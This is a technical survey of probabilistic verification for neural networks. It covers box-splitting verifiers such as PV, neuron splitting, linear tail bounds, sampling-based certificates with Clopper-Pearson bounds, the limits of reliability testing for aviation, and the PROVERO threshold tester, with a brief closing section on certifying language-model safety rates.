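Suppose we cut the square into quarters. The output is at most 1 in the lower-left quarter and at most 1.5 in the two quarters beside it, so these three are safe. In the upper-right quarter it ranges from 1 to 2, so that quarter is undecided. The violation probability is therefore at least 0, since no quarter is certain to violate the property, and at most 0.25, the area of the undecided quarter.

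We now cut the undecided quarter into four boxes, each with an area of 0.0625. The box nearest the centre of the square has outputs of at most 1.5 and is safe. The box in the far corner has outputs of at least 1.5 and violates the property everywhere except at a single point, which has probability zero. In the other two boxes, the output ranges from 1.25 to 1.75. The lower bound is now 0.0625, and adding the two undecided boxes gives an upper bound of 0.1875. The true value is 0.125, the area of the triangle above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$.

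The same sums work for any network and any way of cutting the input space into boxes $B$ that do not overlap:

$$\sum_{B \text{ violating}} P(B) \;\le\; P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \notin Q\big) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{B \text{ safe}} P(B) .$$

The gap between the two bounds is the probability of the undecided boxes. In the example, the gap halves every round, with bounds of 0.094 and 0.156 after the third round and 0.109 and 0.141 after the fourth. How long the verifier must run depends on the threshold. Two rounds are enough to show that the network passes with a threshold of 0.2 and fails with a threshold of 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 takes four rounds because it is closer to the true probability.

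Suppose that small inputs are much more common than large ones. Each coordinate, independently of the other, falls in [0, 0.5] with probability 0.9, in [0.5, 0.75] with probability 0.08 and in [0.75, 1] with probability 0.02. The corner box now has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and each of the two undecided boxes has probability 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016. The same boxes therefore give a lower bound of 0.0004 and an upper bound of 0.0036. Bound propagation does not have to run again, because the distribution affects only the weight of each box.

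An engineer can therefore store the settled boxes and reweight them when the expected inputs change. The new bounds may be looser, though. The upper bound was three times the lower bound under the uniform distribution and is nine times the lower bound under the new one. To tighten the bounds, the verifier would have to split the unsettled boxes that have high probability under the new distribution.

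### The branch-and-bound algorithm

Boetius and colleagues developed this procedure into a general verifier called PV. To bound a single probability, PV starts with one box that covers the whole input space and sets the probability's lower bound to 0 and its upper bound to 1. It then repeats four steps.

1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability, as many as the processor can handle at once.
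2. Use bound propagation to compute lower and upper limits on the output for each selected box.
3. Remove the boxes that are entirely safe or entirely violating, and use their probabilities to update the two bounds.
4. Split each remaining selected box along one input, and go back to step 1.

The first step favours probable boxes because settling them narrows the gap most. The simplest rule for the fourth step is to halve the longest side of the box. PV's usual rule instead tries a cut along each input, uses a quick estimate of how much each cut would improve the output limits, and keeps the best one. This rule is faster in practice, but it may never cut along some input, and the proof that the bounds converge requires cuts along every input. Halving the longest side at regular intervals makes the proof hold again and slows the method only slightly.

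PV handles unbounded inputs by cutting their range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outermost piece soon holds so little probability that the selection step no longer picks it. For a standard normal input, only 0.006% of the probability lies below −4 or above 4. PV cuts whole-number inputs between two integers, and for a category such as "occupation" it separates one value from all the others.

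The method requires a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Such a formula exists for independent inputs with known distributions, for mixtures of these distributions, and for Bayesian networks, which describe each variable by its probabilities given a few others. Correlated normal inputs have no such formula, but one can write them as a linear function of independent normal inputs and add that function to the network as an extra first layer. In all these cases the distribution must be known exactly. Probability boxes relax this requirement by describing a whole family of distributions.

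Bound propagation never puts a box in the wrong class, so the probability bounds are sound, and they need no confidence level because the method does no sampling. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues say that an implementation must account for rounding errors and that theirs does not, so the bounds their program prints are, strictly speaking, not quite certain.

PV also always reaches an answer, with two exceptions. If the true probability equals the threshold exactly, as it would with a threshold of 0.125 in the example above, the bounds close in on the threshold without ever passing it, and the verifier runs forever. The verifier can also run forever if the output lies exactly on its limit over a region with positive probability. Changing the limit or the threshold by a tiny amount removes either problem.

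### Properties that combine several probabilities

Some properties compare probabilities with each other. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion for decisions about people, requires that the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group is not much lower than for an advantaged group:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged})} \ge \gamma .$$

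A common choice for $\gamma$ is 0.8. If a network grants credit to 30% of men, it must then grant credit to at least 24% of women. This property compares the rates in two groups, so there is no single violating input to search for. One worst-case fairness criterion requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. Boetius and colleagues object that a network that never receives this attribute satisfies the criterion trivially, but can still treat the groups very differently through the other inputs.

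To verify demographic parity, PV rewrites the ratio with four probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a person is disadvantaged and gets a yes, $p_2$ that a person is disadvantaged, $p_3$ that a person is advantaged and gets a yes, and $p_4$ that a person is advantaged. The condition becomes

$$\frac{p_1\, p_4}{p_2\, p_3} - \gamma \ge 0 .$$

PV bounds the four probabilities in parallel. After each round it computes the smallest and largest possible values of the left side and stops when both have the same sign. For example, suppose the two groups are equally large, so that $p_2 = p_4 = 0.5$, and $p_1$ lies between 0.10 and 0.14 and $p_3$ between 0.15 and 0.18. The ratio is then between 0.10/0.18 = 0.56 and 0.14/0.15 = 0.93, so it could be above or below 0.8. If more splitting narrows $p_1$ to between 0.11 and 0.12 and $p_3$ to between 0.16 and 0.17, the ratio is at most 0.75, and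 PV can conclude that the network fails without computing either rate precisely.

FairSquare, a verifier from 2017, already combined boxes and probabilities in this way for fairness properties, but it refined the boxes with a constraint solver, and every call to the solver is slow. Boetius and colleagues ran PV and FairSquare on FairSquare's own benchmark, which has two or three inputs and networks with only one or two hidden units. PV decided four more instances than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. On the instances both decided, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

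### Running times on larger problems

A larger comparison used one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The task was to bound the probability of each of the network's five possible outputs when a given input varies slightly. PV averaged 21 seconds over 125 such problems, with a maximum of 209 seconds. SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier that divides the input space into regions with slanted sides, averaged 33 minutes.

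Boetius and colleagues took the 33-minute figure from the SpaceScanner paper because they could find no public code for the tool. They also had to draw their own reference inputs at random. SpaceScanner ran on a faster computer, so hardware does not explain the difference in running time. However, only two of the network's five inputs varied, which makes the task much easier than the safety property in the previous section, where all five vary.

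The table gives PV's bounds on the violation rate for that property (no "clear of conflict" when a slow intruder is far away) after three running times on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4_9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
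| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

After one hour the three intervals no longer overlap, so it is certain that network 4_9 violates the property least often and 5_8 most often. CountingProVe's intervals did not establish this after four hours. Sampling can still be faster for a rough upper bound. In a wider comparison, PV was both faster than ε-ProVe and gave tighter bounds in 13 of 36 cases.

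The team also built a harder benchmark from US census data to find the limits of PV. A network with ten hidden units predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV checks demographic parity between the sexes. The number of inputs ranges from one to eight. PV decided every instance with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but reached the one-hour time limit with eight.

All the census inputs are discrete, so one can also try every combination. Four inputs have 38,000 combinations and eight have 2.4 billion. On that desktop computer, trying them all was faster than PV for up to three inputs and slower for four or more. A graphics processor might change this result. At the speed Marzari and colleagues reached, a million input points in 0.6 seconds, trying all 2.4 billion combinations would take 24 minutes.

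With four inputs, PV's running time hardly changed as the network grew from ten hidden units to 10,000. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks did not predict income any better, so their boundaries between "yes" and "no" may have been no more complicated than those of the smaller networks.

### Why the number of inputs is the limit

The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. With $d$ inputs, halving the width of these boxes multiplies their number by about $2^{d-1}$, as in exact counting, but only halves the gap between the bounds. Reaching a gap of $g$ therefore takes roughly $(1/g)^{d-1}$ boxes. For a gap of 1%, this is about 100 boxes with two inputs, $10^8$ with five and $10^{16}$ with nine.

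The hour-long runs in the table fit this estimate. For network 4_3, the gap fell from 1.65 percentage points after one minute to 0.63 after an hour, a factor of 2.6. With five inputs, that should take about $2.6^4 \approx 46$ times as many boxes, and the run took 60 times as long. The results for network 5_8 are almost identical. The gap for 4_9 shrank faster, by a factor of about seven.

For images the trouble starts much earlier. If a verifier cuts the input space evenly into a billion boxes, each box results from only 30 halvings. For a 784-pixel image, at least 754 pixels in every box still have their full range. The output limits for such a box are hardly better than those for the whole space, so the verifier may leave every box undecided. The estimate of $(1/g)^{d-1}$ doesn't apply at that stage, because it assumes boxes small enough for bound propagation to be accurate.

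Neither argument proves that high-dimensional problems are infeasible. A network may ignore most of its inputs, or the boundary may run through an improbable part of the space. The general problem is #P-hard, which rules out a method that is fast on all networks but not one that is fast on a particular network.

### Cutting along the boundary

Halving a box is wasteful if the boundary between safe and violating inputs runs close to one side. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to decide where to cut. The method assumes Gaussian inputs and also starts each round with the most probable undecided box. It draws random inputs from this box and runs them through the network. If some are safe and others violating, it mostly keeps samples whose outputs are close to the limit.

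The method then fits a regression tree to the samples. The tree makes a series of cuts, each along one input, at the places that best separate high outputs from low ones. The resulting pieces are again boxes, and bound propagation checks each of them. A box counts as safe or violating only after this check, so an unlucky sample can lead to a poor cut but can't make the final bounds wrong. ε-ProVe, by contrast, calls a box safe if all its samples are safe.

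Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on the safety property above, now with Gaussian inputs. After 47 to 386 seconds, the gaps between their lower and upper bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. A basic branch-and-bound program exceeded two hours on every network. This comparison favors the new method because the basic program always halves the longest side and lacks PV's better rule for choosing cuts. The published results also omit the basic program's bounds, although branch and bound has valid bounds at any time. Bounds for both methods are published for similar networks that use tanh, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU. On those networks, Li and colleagues' regression trees left gaps of 1.4 to 7.8 points, while the basic program took longer and left gaps of 1.6 to 23.2 points.

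The gaps are this large partly because the program stops once no undecided box has a probability above $10^{-5}$, and thousands of boxes below that threshold can together have a probability of several percent.

The second test used a network that controls a simulated landing rocket, with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The program took only 13 to 34 seconds, but the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points over four combinations of network and property. With a gap of 65 points, we learn very little about how often the rocket tilts the wrong way. Li and colleagues did not run the basic program on this test because they expected it to fail with so many inputs, and they write that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

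### Linear bounds and a tail bound

An older approach avoids splitting altogether, and it can handle images. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, started from the linear bounds that worst-case verifiers compute anyway. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of one rival label, so that the network prefers the rival when $g(x) < 0$. For every input in a norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, bound propagation gives weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$ with

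$$g(x) \ge \sum_i a_i x_i + b .$$

Write $\mu$ for the value of the right side at $x_0$. A worst-case verifier assumes that every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction, so it needs $\mu > \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. Random noise rarely conspires like this. If the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than $\varepsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, gives

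$$P\big(g(x) \le 0\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2 \sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose an image has 784 pixels and every weight is 1 or −1. The worst-case condition is $\mu > 784\,\varepsilon$. For a violation probability of at most 0.01%, $\mu \ge 28\,\varepsilon\sqrt{2 \ln 10{,}000} \approx 120\,\varepsilon$ is enough. This margin is less than a sixth as large because the harmful and harmless changes mostly cancel.

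The measured gains were much smaller. Averaging over ten images, Weng and colleagues compared the largest radius they could certify in the worst case with the largest they could certify when allowing a violation probability of 0.01%. For a small network on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the radius grew from 0.027 to 0.049, or 79%. For a network with seven layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each, it grew by only 11%, from 0.00189 to 0.00209.

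The linear bounds cause most of the difference, because they have to hold in the whole ball and get looser as it grows. For the CIFAR-10 network, raising the allowed violation probability from 0.01% to 95% increased the certified radius only from 0.00209 to 0.00210. At that radius, almost no margin remains at the centre of the ball, so better statistics can't help.

The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a guaranteed lower bound, computed without sampling, on the probability that the noise does not change the label.

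This guarantee covers bounded noise. For Gaussian noise the paper gives only an approximation, because some noisy images fall outside the ball where the linear bounds hold. Weng and colleagues choose a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon/3$ so that at least 99.7% of the probability lies inside, but that figure is right only for a single pixel. With independent noise on 784 pixels at exactly $\varepsilon/3$, the chance that all of them stay within $\varepsilon$ is $0.9973^{784}$, or about 12%. The formula may still be a good estimate, but the linear bounds it uses are unproven for most noisy images.

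### Splitting on neurons

A single pair of linear bounds is often too loose, and splitting on inputs hardly helps with images. Worst-case verifiers for large networks can instead split on a neuron, treating the case where its ReLU's input is negative separately from the case where it is not. Within each case the ReLU is linear, so its bounds can be exact. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends this idea to probabilities.

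The network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ shows the advantage of splitting on hidden units. If outputs above 0.5 count as violations, input splitting never finishes on this network, whereas splitting on its two hidden units finishes after four cases. Two of the cases contain at most the diagonal, so they have probability zero. In the other two, the output is exactly $x_1 - x_2$ or $x_2 - x_1$, and each contains a triangle of violating inputs with area 0.125. The violation probability is therefore 0.25.

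In general, each case is a list of neurons with their signs. BaB-prob computes linear bounds on the output and on the values entering those neurons. It then bounds the probability that the case occurs and the output is acceptable, using one set of linear inequalities for the lower bound and another for the upper. Summing these bounds over all cases bounds the total probability. BaB-prob always splits the case with the largest gap between its bounds, and a case has no gap once the signs of all neurons are settled. The number of neurons is finite, so the process ends, though a network with 300 undecided neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases.

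Wang and Tsiotras propose two ways to choose the next neuron to split. One goes through the layers in order, because the linear bounds on a neuron are exact once the earlier layers are settled. The other uses a score from worst-case verification to estimate how much a split would help, and skips neurons whose bounds are too uncertain. The first worked better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter across an image.

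The drawback is the integration step. The cases have slanted sides, and no simple formula gives the probability of such a region in high dimensions, even under a Gaussian distribution. Boetius and colleagues say they split on inputs for this reason. Wang and Tsiotras prove their algorithm sound assuming these probabilities are exact, but in the experiments they estimate each one from 100,000 random samples, so the reported results are only probably sound. They calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they solved. This calculation ignores that the program checks its estimates repeatedly and stops at a favourable one, so the true confidence is probably a little lower.

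The experiments tested whether a network scores the correct label above one randomly chosen incorrect label with a probability of at least 95% under Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided within a two-minute time limit. The contest benchmarks come from the annual verification competition.

| Problem | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, scores |
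|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn (contest) | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| ACAS Xu (contest) | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp (contest) | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

Input splitting does better on the first two rows and worse on all the others. Its success rates might be somewhat higher with better settings, since these limited PV to four or eight boxes at a time, far fewer than a modern graphics processor can handle. Better settings would make little difference on images, because even a billion boxes can split only a few of the pixels.

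The noise in the image experiments was also very weak. On MNIST, 99.7% of it lies in a ball of radius 0.02. If this is a Euclidean ball and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.0007 per pixel, while neighbouring grey levels in a normal image file are 0.004 apart. So even the successes in the lower rows involve changes that rounding to the nearest grey level would almost always remove.

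### Probabilistic star sets

A related family of methods follows the input distribution forward through the network instead of working backwards from the output. A star set describes a region by a centre, some directions and linear limits on how far the region extends along them. A linear layer turns one star set into another exactly. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the set splits in two, so the last layer has many sets, each with a linear formula for the output. A probabilistic star set also carries a Gaussian distribution over distances along its directions, and adding up the probabilities of the violating parts gives the violation probability.

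The number of sets can double with each undecided neuron, so the tool ProbStar drops sets whose probability is below a cut-off. The total probability of the dropped sets is the gap between its lower and upper bounds. ProbStar works only for ReLU networks, because the splitting depends on each piece being linear.

Li and colleagues mainly compared their regression trees with ProbStar. On each of the nine ACAS Xu networks, ProbStar took longer and left a wider gap between its lower and upper bounds, ranging from 4.6 to 12.0 percentage points. The trees' improvement was greatest on network 1_6, where Li and colleagues had tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations. ProbStar nevertheless proved a higher minimum violation probability on eight of the nine networks. For network 1_6, it proved that the violation probability is between 0.28% and 6.6%, while the trees proved that it is at most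 1.5% but could not rule out zero. Both sets of bounds refer to the same probability, so together they show that it lies between 0.28% and 1.5%.

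## What can random testing certify?

Sound methods analyze a network layer by layer, and on images they are often inconclusive. Random testing only requires running the network. The verifier draws inputs from the stated distribution, counts the violations and uses the count to bound the violation probability. A major advantage of such methods, according to Wang and Tsiotras, is that they apply to arbitrary networks. However, the bound is only probably sound.

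### From a count to a bound

Suppose that a network violates its property with unknown probability $p$, and that the verifier draws $n$ independent inputs. The number of violations $K$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} .$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 500, we expect five violations, and the chance of seeing none is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.66%. A verifier that sees none can therefore rule out 1% and everything above it, with a risk of error below 1%. Clopper and Pearson turned this reasoning into a general bound in 1934. Their upper bound is the largest violation probability that would still produce so few violations with a chance of at least $\delta$. After $k$ violations in $n$ samples, it is the solution $u$ of

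$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \delta .$$

The lower bound comes from the same equation with the sum running from $k$ to $n$. Each bound holds with confidence at least $1 - \delta$. An interval with the same overall confidence uses $\delta/2$ at each end. The method doesn't use a normal approximation, so it is also valid for small samples.

Small samples give weak bounds, though. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules that decide when a language model should decline to answer, with bounds computed at 95% confidence. With no failures among 41 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7%, and with none among 22 it is 13%. One model failed once in 28 cases, an observed rate of 3.6%, but the rule did not pass because the upper bound was 16% and the limit was 15%.

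When there are no violations at all, the equation shrinks to $(1-u)^n = \delta$, which is the earlier formula for clean samples in another form. Solving it for $u$ gives

$$u = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n} .$$

By the zero-failure rule, if $n$ independent random samples produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is about $4.6/n$ at 99% confidence and about $3/n$ at 95%. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of samples needed for the same bound, but a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many samples.

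### Ten thousand samples against four hours of counting

CountingProVe combines random cuts with exact counting. Its intervals have the same kind of guarantee as those from random sampling, so the two methods can be compared directly. If 300 of 10,000 uniform samples violate a property, the 99% interval for the violation rate is 2.58% to 3.47%, which is 0.89 percentage points wide. CountingProVe's intervals for the 34 aircraft networks averaged 2.83 points wide and took about four hours each. At the speed Marzari and colleagues later reached on a larger network, evaluating 10,000 inputs would take six milliseconds.

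The difference also appears at other rates. Sampling intervals are widest at a rate of 50%, where 10,000 samples give an interval about 2.6 points wide. For a five-input network near that rate, CountingProVe took 124 minutes to produce an interval 3.63 points wide. For a ten-input network, it took five hours to produce an interval about 3 points wide, while 10,000 samples would give 2.2. On all twelve networks in the paper's main results, 10,000 samples would give a narrower interval than CountingProVe did. CountingProVe also draws at least 1.5 million random inputs before each cut. At a rate of 3%, the inputs drawn for the first cut alone would give an interval 0.07 points wide.

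Sampling compares well even with the sound bounds of PV, the branch-and-bound verifier. Aircraft network 4_3 has an exact violation rate of 1.43%. If 143 of 10,000 samples violate the property, the 99% confidence interval is 1.14% to 1.76%. PV's interval after an hour was 1.12% to 1.75%. PV's bounds are certain, apart from rounding errors, so waiting for them makes sense only for someone who can't accept a 1% risk of error.

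Unlike sampling, exact methods produce a list of boxes, which a shield needs, and can measure rates too low to show up in a sample. ProVe_SLR, the exact counter, found a violation rate of 0.00012% in one network. At that rate, a million random samples contain no violations about 30% of the time. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper bound of 0.00046%, which is correct but about four times the true rate, and the lower bound is zero.

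### One in a billion

To show with 99% confidence that a violation probability is at most one in a billion, a verifier needs $\ln(100)/10^{-9}$, or about 4.6 billion, samples with no violations. The table gives the number of samples and the running time for several targets. The running times assume either 0.6 microseconds per input, which Marzari and colleagues reached on a small network, or 3 milliseconds, which Baluta and colleagues report for large image classifiers.

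| Largest violation probability per input | Clean samples needed | Small network | Large image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,605 | 0.003 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 3 seconds | 4 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 46 minutes | 160 days |
| 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 158,000 years |

The last row comes from aviation, where requirements apply to hours of flight, not single inputs. In 1993 two papers argued that testing cannot show that a system meets such requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. If it processes ten inputs per second, it handles 360,000 inputs, so the failure probability per input can be at most $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$. The mean time to failure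 must be about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers running one copy in real time would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They start with no opinion about the failure rate and observe $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

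$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

After a thousand hours of testing without failure, a system's chance of surviving a ten-hour mission is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. Its chance of running for another thousand hours without failure is 50%, so showing a median time to failure of a billion hours takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion of the system, but to claim a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, they would essentially have to believe the claim beforehand.

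Neither paper treats such requirements as absurd. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one failure per $10^9$ hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They object that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate.

Redundancy gets around the problem only to the extent that programs fail independently. If three programs each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them fail in the same hour only about three times in $10^8$ hours, and testers can check the individual rates in a reasonable time. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. The same objection applies to a vote among several neural networks, especially if they were all trained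 on the same data. Butler and Finelli add that if the true rate of joint failures were $10^{-7}$ per hour, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty fix can make a program arbitrarily worse, so failure-free hours before a fix are weak evidence about the program after it. Retraining a neural network is an extreme case of a fix because it changes every weight at once.

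According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

For small networks, the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that some systems can be tested much faster than real time, but saw little use for this in flight control, where a test took at least as long as the real computation. A graphics processor can run a small network about 170,000 times as fast as their assumed 0.1 seconds per test. At that speed, a hundred processors would finish the tests in the last row of the table in about four months. Checking the answers used to be slow as well, but a written output condition takes almost no time to evaluate.

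This doesn't justify the claim about flight, because the samples have to come from the distribution that the aircraft will encounter. If the simulated distribution omits a situation that arises once in $10^{12}$ inputs, and the network fails in that situation, the true violation probability is 360 times the target, however many samples the testers collect without a violation.

### Testing against a threshold

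A verifier that only has to decide whether the violation probability is below a threshold can often stop early. PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, uses this observation to check the thresholded property defined earlier, with threshold $\theta$ and tolerance $\eta$. Each of its answers should hold with confidence $1 - \delta$.

The obvious approach is to estimate $p$ to within $\eta/2$ and compare the estimate with the threshold. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this takes $12 \ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples. For a tolerance of $\eta = 0.001$ and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), that is over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a network that takes 70.9 milliseconds per image. The formula depends on neither $p$ nor the threshold, so the number of samples is the same even for a network that violates the property on 30% of inputs when the threshold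 is 10%.

PROVERO replaces the single estimate with a series of easier tests. Each test compares two values $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, and it is supposed to tell $p \le \theta_1$ from $p > \theta_2$. It draws

$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2 - \theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta'}$$

samples and compares the observed violation rate with a cut-off between the two values. The further apart the values are, the fewer samples the test takes. Tests below the threshold can only end the run with "yes", and tests above $\theta + \eta$ can only end it with "no". PROVERO alternates between the two sides and halves the distance each time a test settles nothing. If the distances on both sides shrink to the tolerance, it finally compares $\theta$ with $\theta + \eta$ directly. Every test uses fresh samples and a smaller error probability $\delta'$, which is $\delta$ divided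 by the largest possible number of tests, so that all errors together stay below $\delta$.

With $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a network whose true violation probability is 0.3, the run goes roughly as follows.

1. Compare 0 with 0.1, using 152 samples. PROVERO answers "yes" only if none of them violates the property, which is practically impossible here.
2. Compare 0.101 with 1, using 37 samples. The answer is "no" if more than 35% violate the property. With a true rate of 30%, this usually settles nothing.
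3. Compare 0.05 with 0.1, using 2,110 samples. The observed rate would have to be below 7.3% for a "yes".
4. Compare 0.101 with 0.55, using 96 samples. The answer is "no" if more than 25.6% violate the property, which happens about five times out of six.

A run that ends here has used about 2,400 samples. If it continues, the next test below the threshold adds about 10,000 more. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 samples for this example.

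PROVERO was tested on 38 image classifiers with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units, to check whether the adversarial density around an image was below thresholds from 0.01% to 1%. On the smaller networks, which classify handwritten digits, it used 27 times fewer samples than the estimation formula with a tolerance of 0.01 and 687 times fewer with a tolerance of 0.001. On five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it used about 74 times fewer. It finished each ImageNet image within 2,000 seconds, while ERAN, a worst-case verifier, timed out on all five networks. The two tools had different tasks, however, because ERAN was trying to prove that no violating input exists, which is a much stronger statement than a low density.

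Baluta and colleagues also tested PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and certifies a radius around each image. At five times that radius, PROVERO still found with 99% confidence that the adversarial density was below 1%, using about 21,000 samples per image.

The savings of 27 to 687 times are relative to a formula that gives far more samples than necessary. For a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1%, a textbook statistical test would draw 10,600 samples and pass the network if at most four violate the property. By the binomial formula, a network with a violation probability of 0.01% fails this test 0.5% of the time, and a network at 0.11% passes slightly less than 1% of the time. PROVERO averaged 80,424 samples at these settings. For the ImageNet networks, with threshold and tolerance both 0.1%, about 33,000 samples and a limit of 47 violations would be enough, compared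 with roughly 740,000 samples for PROVERO. PROVERO's approach is better when the tolerance is much smaller than the threshold and the true probability is far from both. In the worked example, a fixed-size test would need about two million samples.

There is also a gap in the soundness proof. It uses a standard limit on how far an observed rate $\hat p$ can exceed its mean $\mu$,

$$P(\hat p \ge \mu + \eta) \le e^{-N\eta^2/(3\mu)},$$

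and Baluta and colleagues state it for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1, although it holds in general only for $\eta \le \mu$. Suppose that $\mu = 0.001$ and $N = 16$. A single violation makes the observed rate 6.25%, and the formula puts the chance of this at about one in $10^9$, but the real chance is 1.6%. The ImageNet settings run into exactly this case. PROVERO starts there by comparing 0.002 with 1, which takes about 16 samples, and one violation among them is enough for a "no". A network with a violation probability of 0.1%, which ought to pass, is therefore rejected at this step 1.6% of the time, more than the 1% allowed for the entire run.

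The error affects only "no" answers. A wrong "yes" would require an observed rate far below its mean, and the bound on the probability of that is valid. PROVERO's certificates of low density therefore still hold, but some networks close to the threshold may fail certification more often than they should.

### What can make the certificate wrong

The certificates in this section depend on how the verifier collected its samples, not on the network's size, architecture or number of inputs. A thousand samples without a violation justify the same bound for a network with two inputs as for one with a million, although the larger network takes longer to run.

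The samples have to be independent draws from the stated distribution. Suppose a team tests a camera system on 100,000 frames from ten car journeys. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the frames may carry little more information than ten independent samples, and a bound computed with $n = 100{,}000$ would be far too low.

The network must also be chosen before the samples are drawn. Suppose an engineer tests 100 candidate networks on 460 inputs each, and every candidate violates the property on just over 1% of inputs. For a network chosen in advance, a run with no violations would justify a bound of 1% at 99% confidence. Each candidate has slightly less than a 1% chance of such a run, but the chance that at least one of the 100 has one is about 60%. If the engineer picks that network and reports the bound, the claim is false.

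One remedy is to tune on one set of data and certify on another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* chooses its thresholds on a tuning set, freezes them and then counts failures on fresh questions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead lets the engineer compare several finalists on the certification data. It fixes a list of $N$ candidate prompts beforehand and computes each Clopper-Pearson bound with an error probability of $\delta/N$. All the bounds then hold together with confidence $1 - \delta$, so the engineer can safely choose any prompt that passes. In the example with 100 networks, this correction doubles the clean samples needed, from 460 to about 920.

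Even when each certificate has high confidence, a large set of them can include many wrong answers. Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on about 37,000 combinations of image and perturbation size, each at 99% confidence, so a few hundred wrong answers would be consistent with the guarantee.

Stopping early is another form of selection. The binomial bound assumes the verifier chose $n$ in advance. Someone who recalculates the bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances of a lucky result. PROVERO accounts for its early stops by dividing $\delta$ among its tests.

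### Certificates for language models

Sampling suits language models because they are far too large for the sound methods and many are accessible only through a provider's interface. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure: draw independent prompts from a distribution, evaluate each response, count the good ones and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, one might test whether a model responds safely with probability at least 0.99 to a prompt drawn at random from a distribution of "harm-eliciting" prompts. By the zero-failure rule, 459 safe responses in a row would establish this at 99% confidence.

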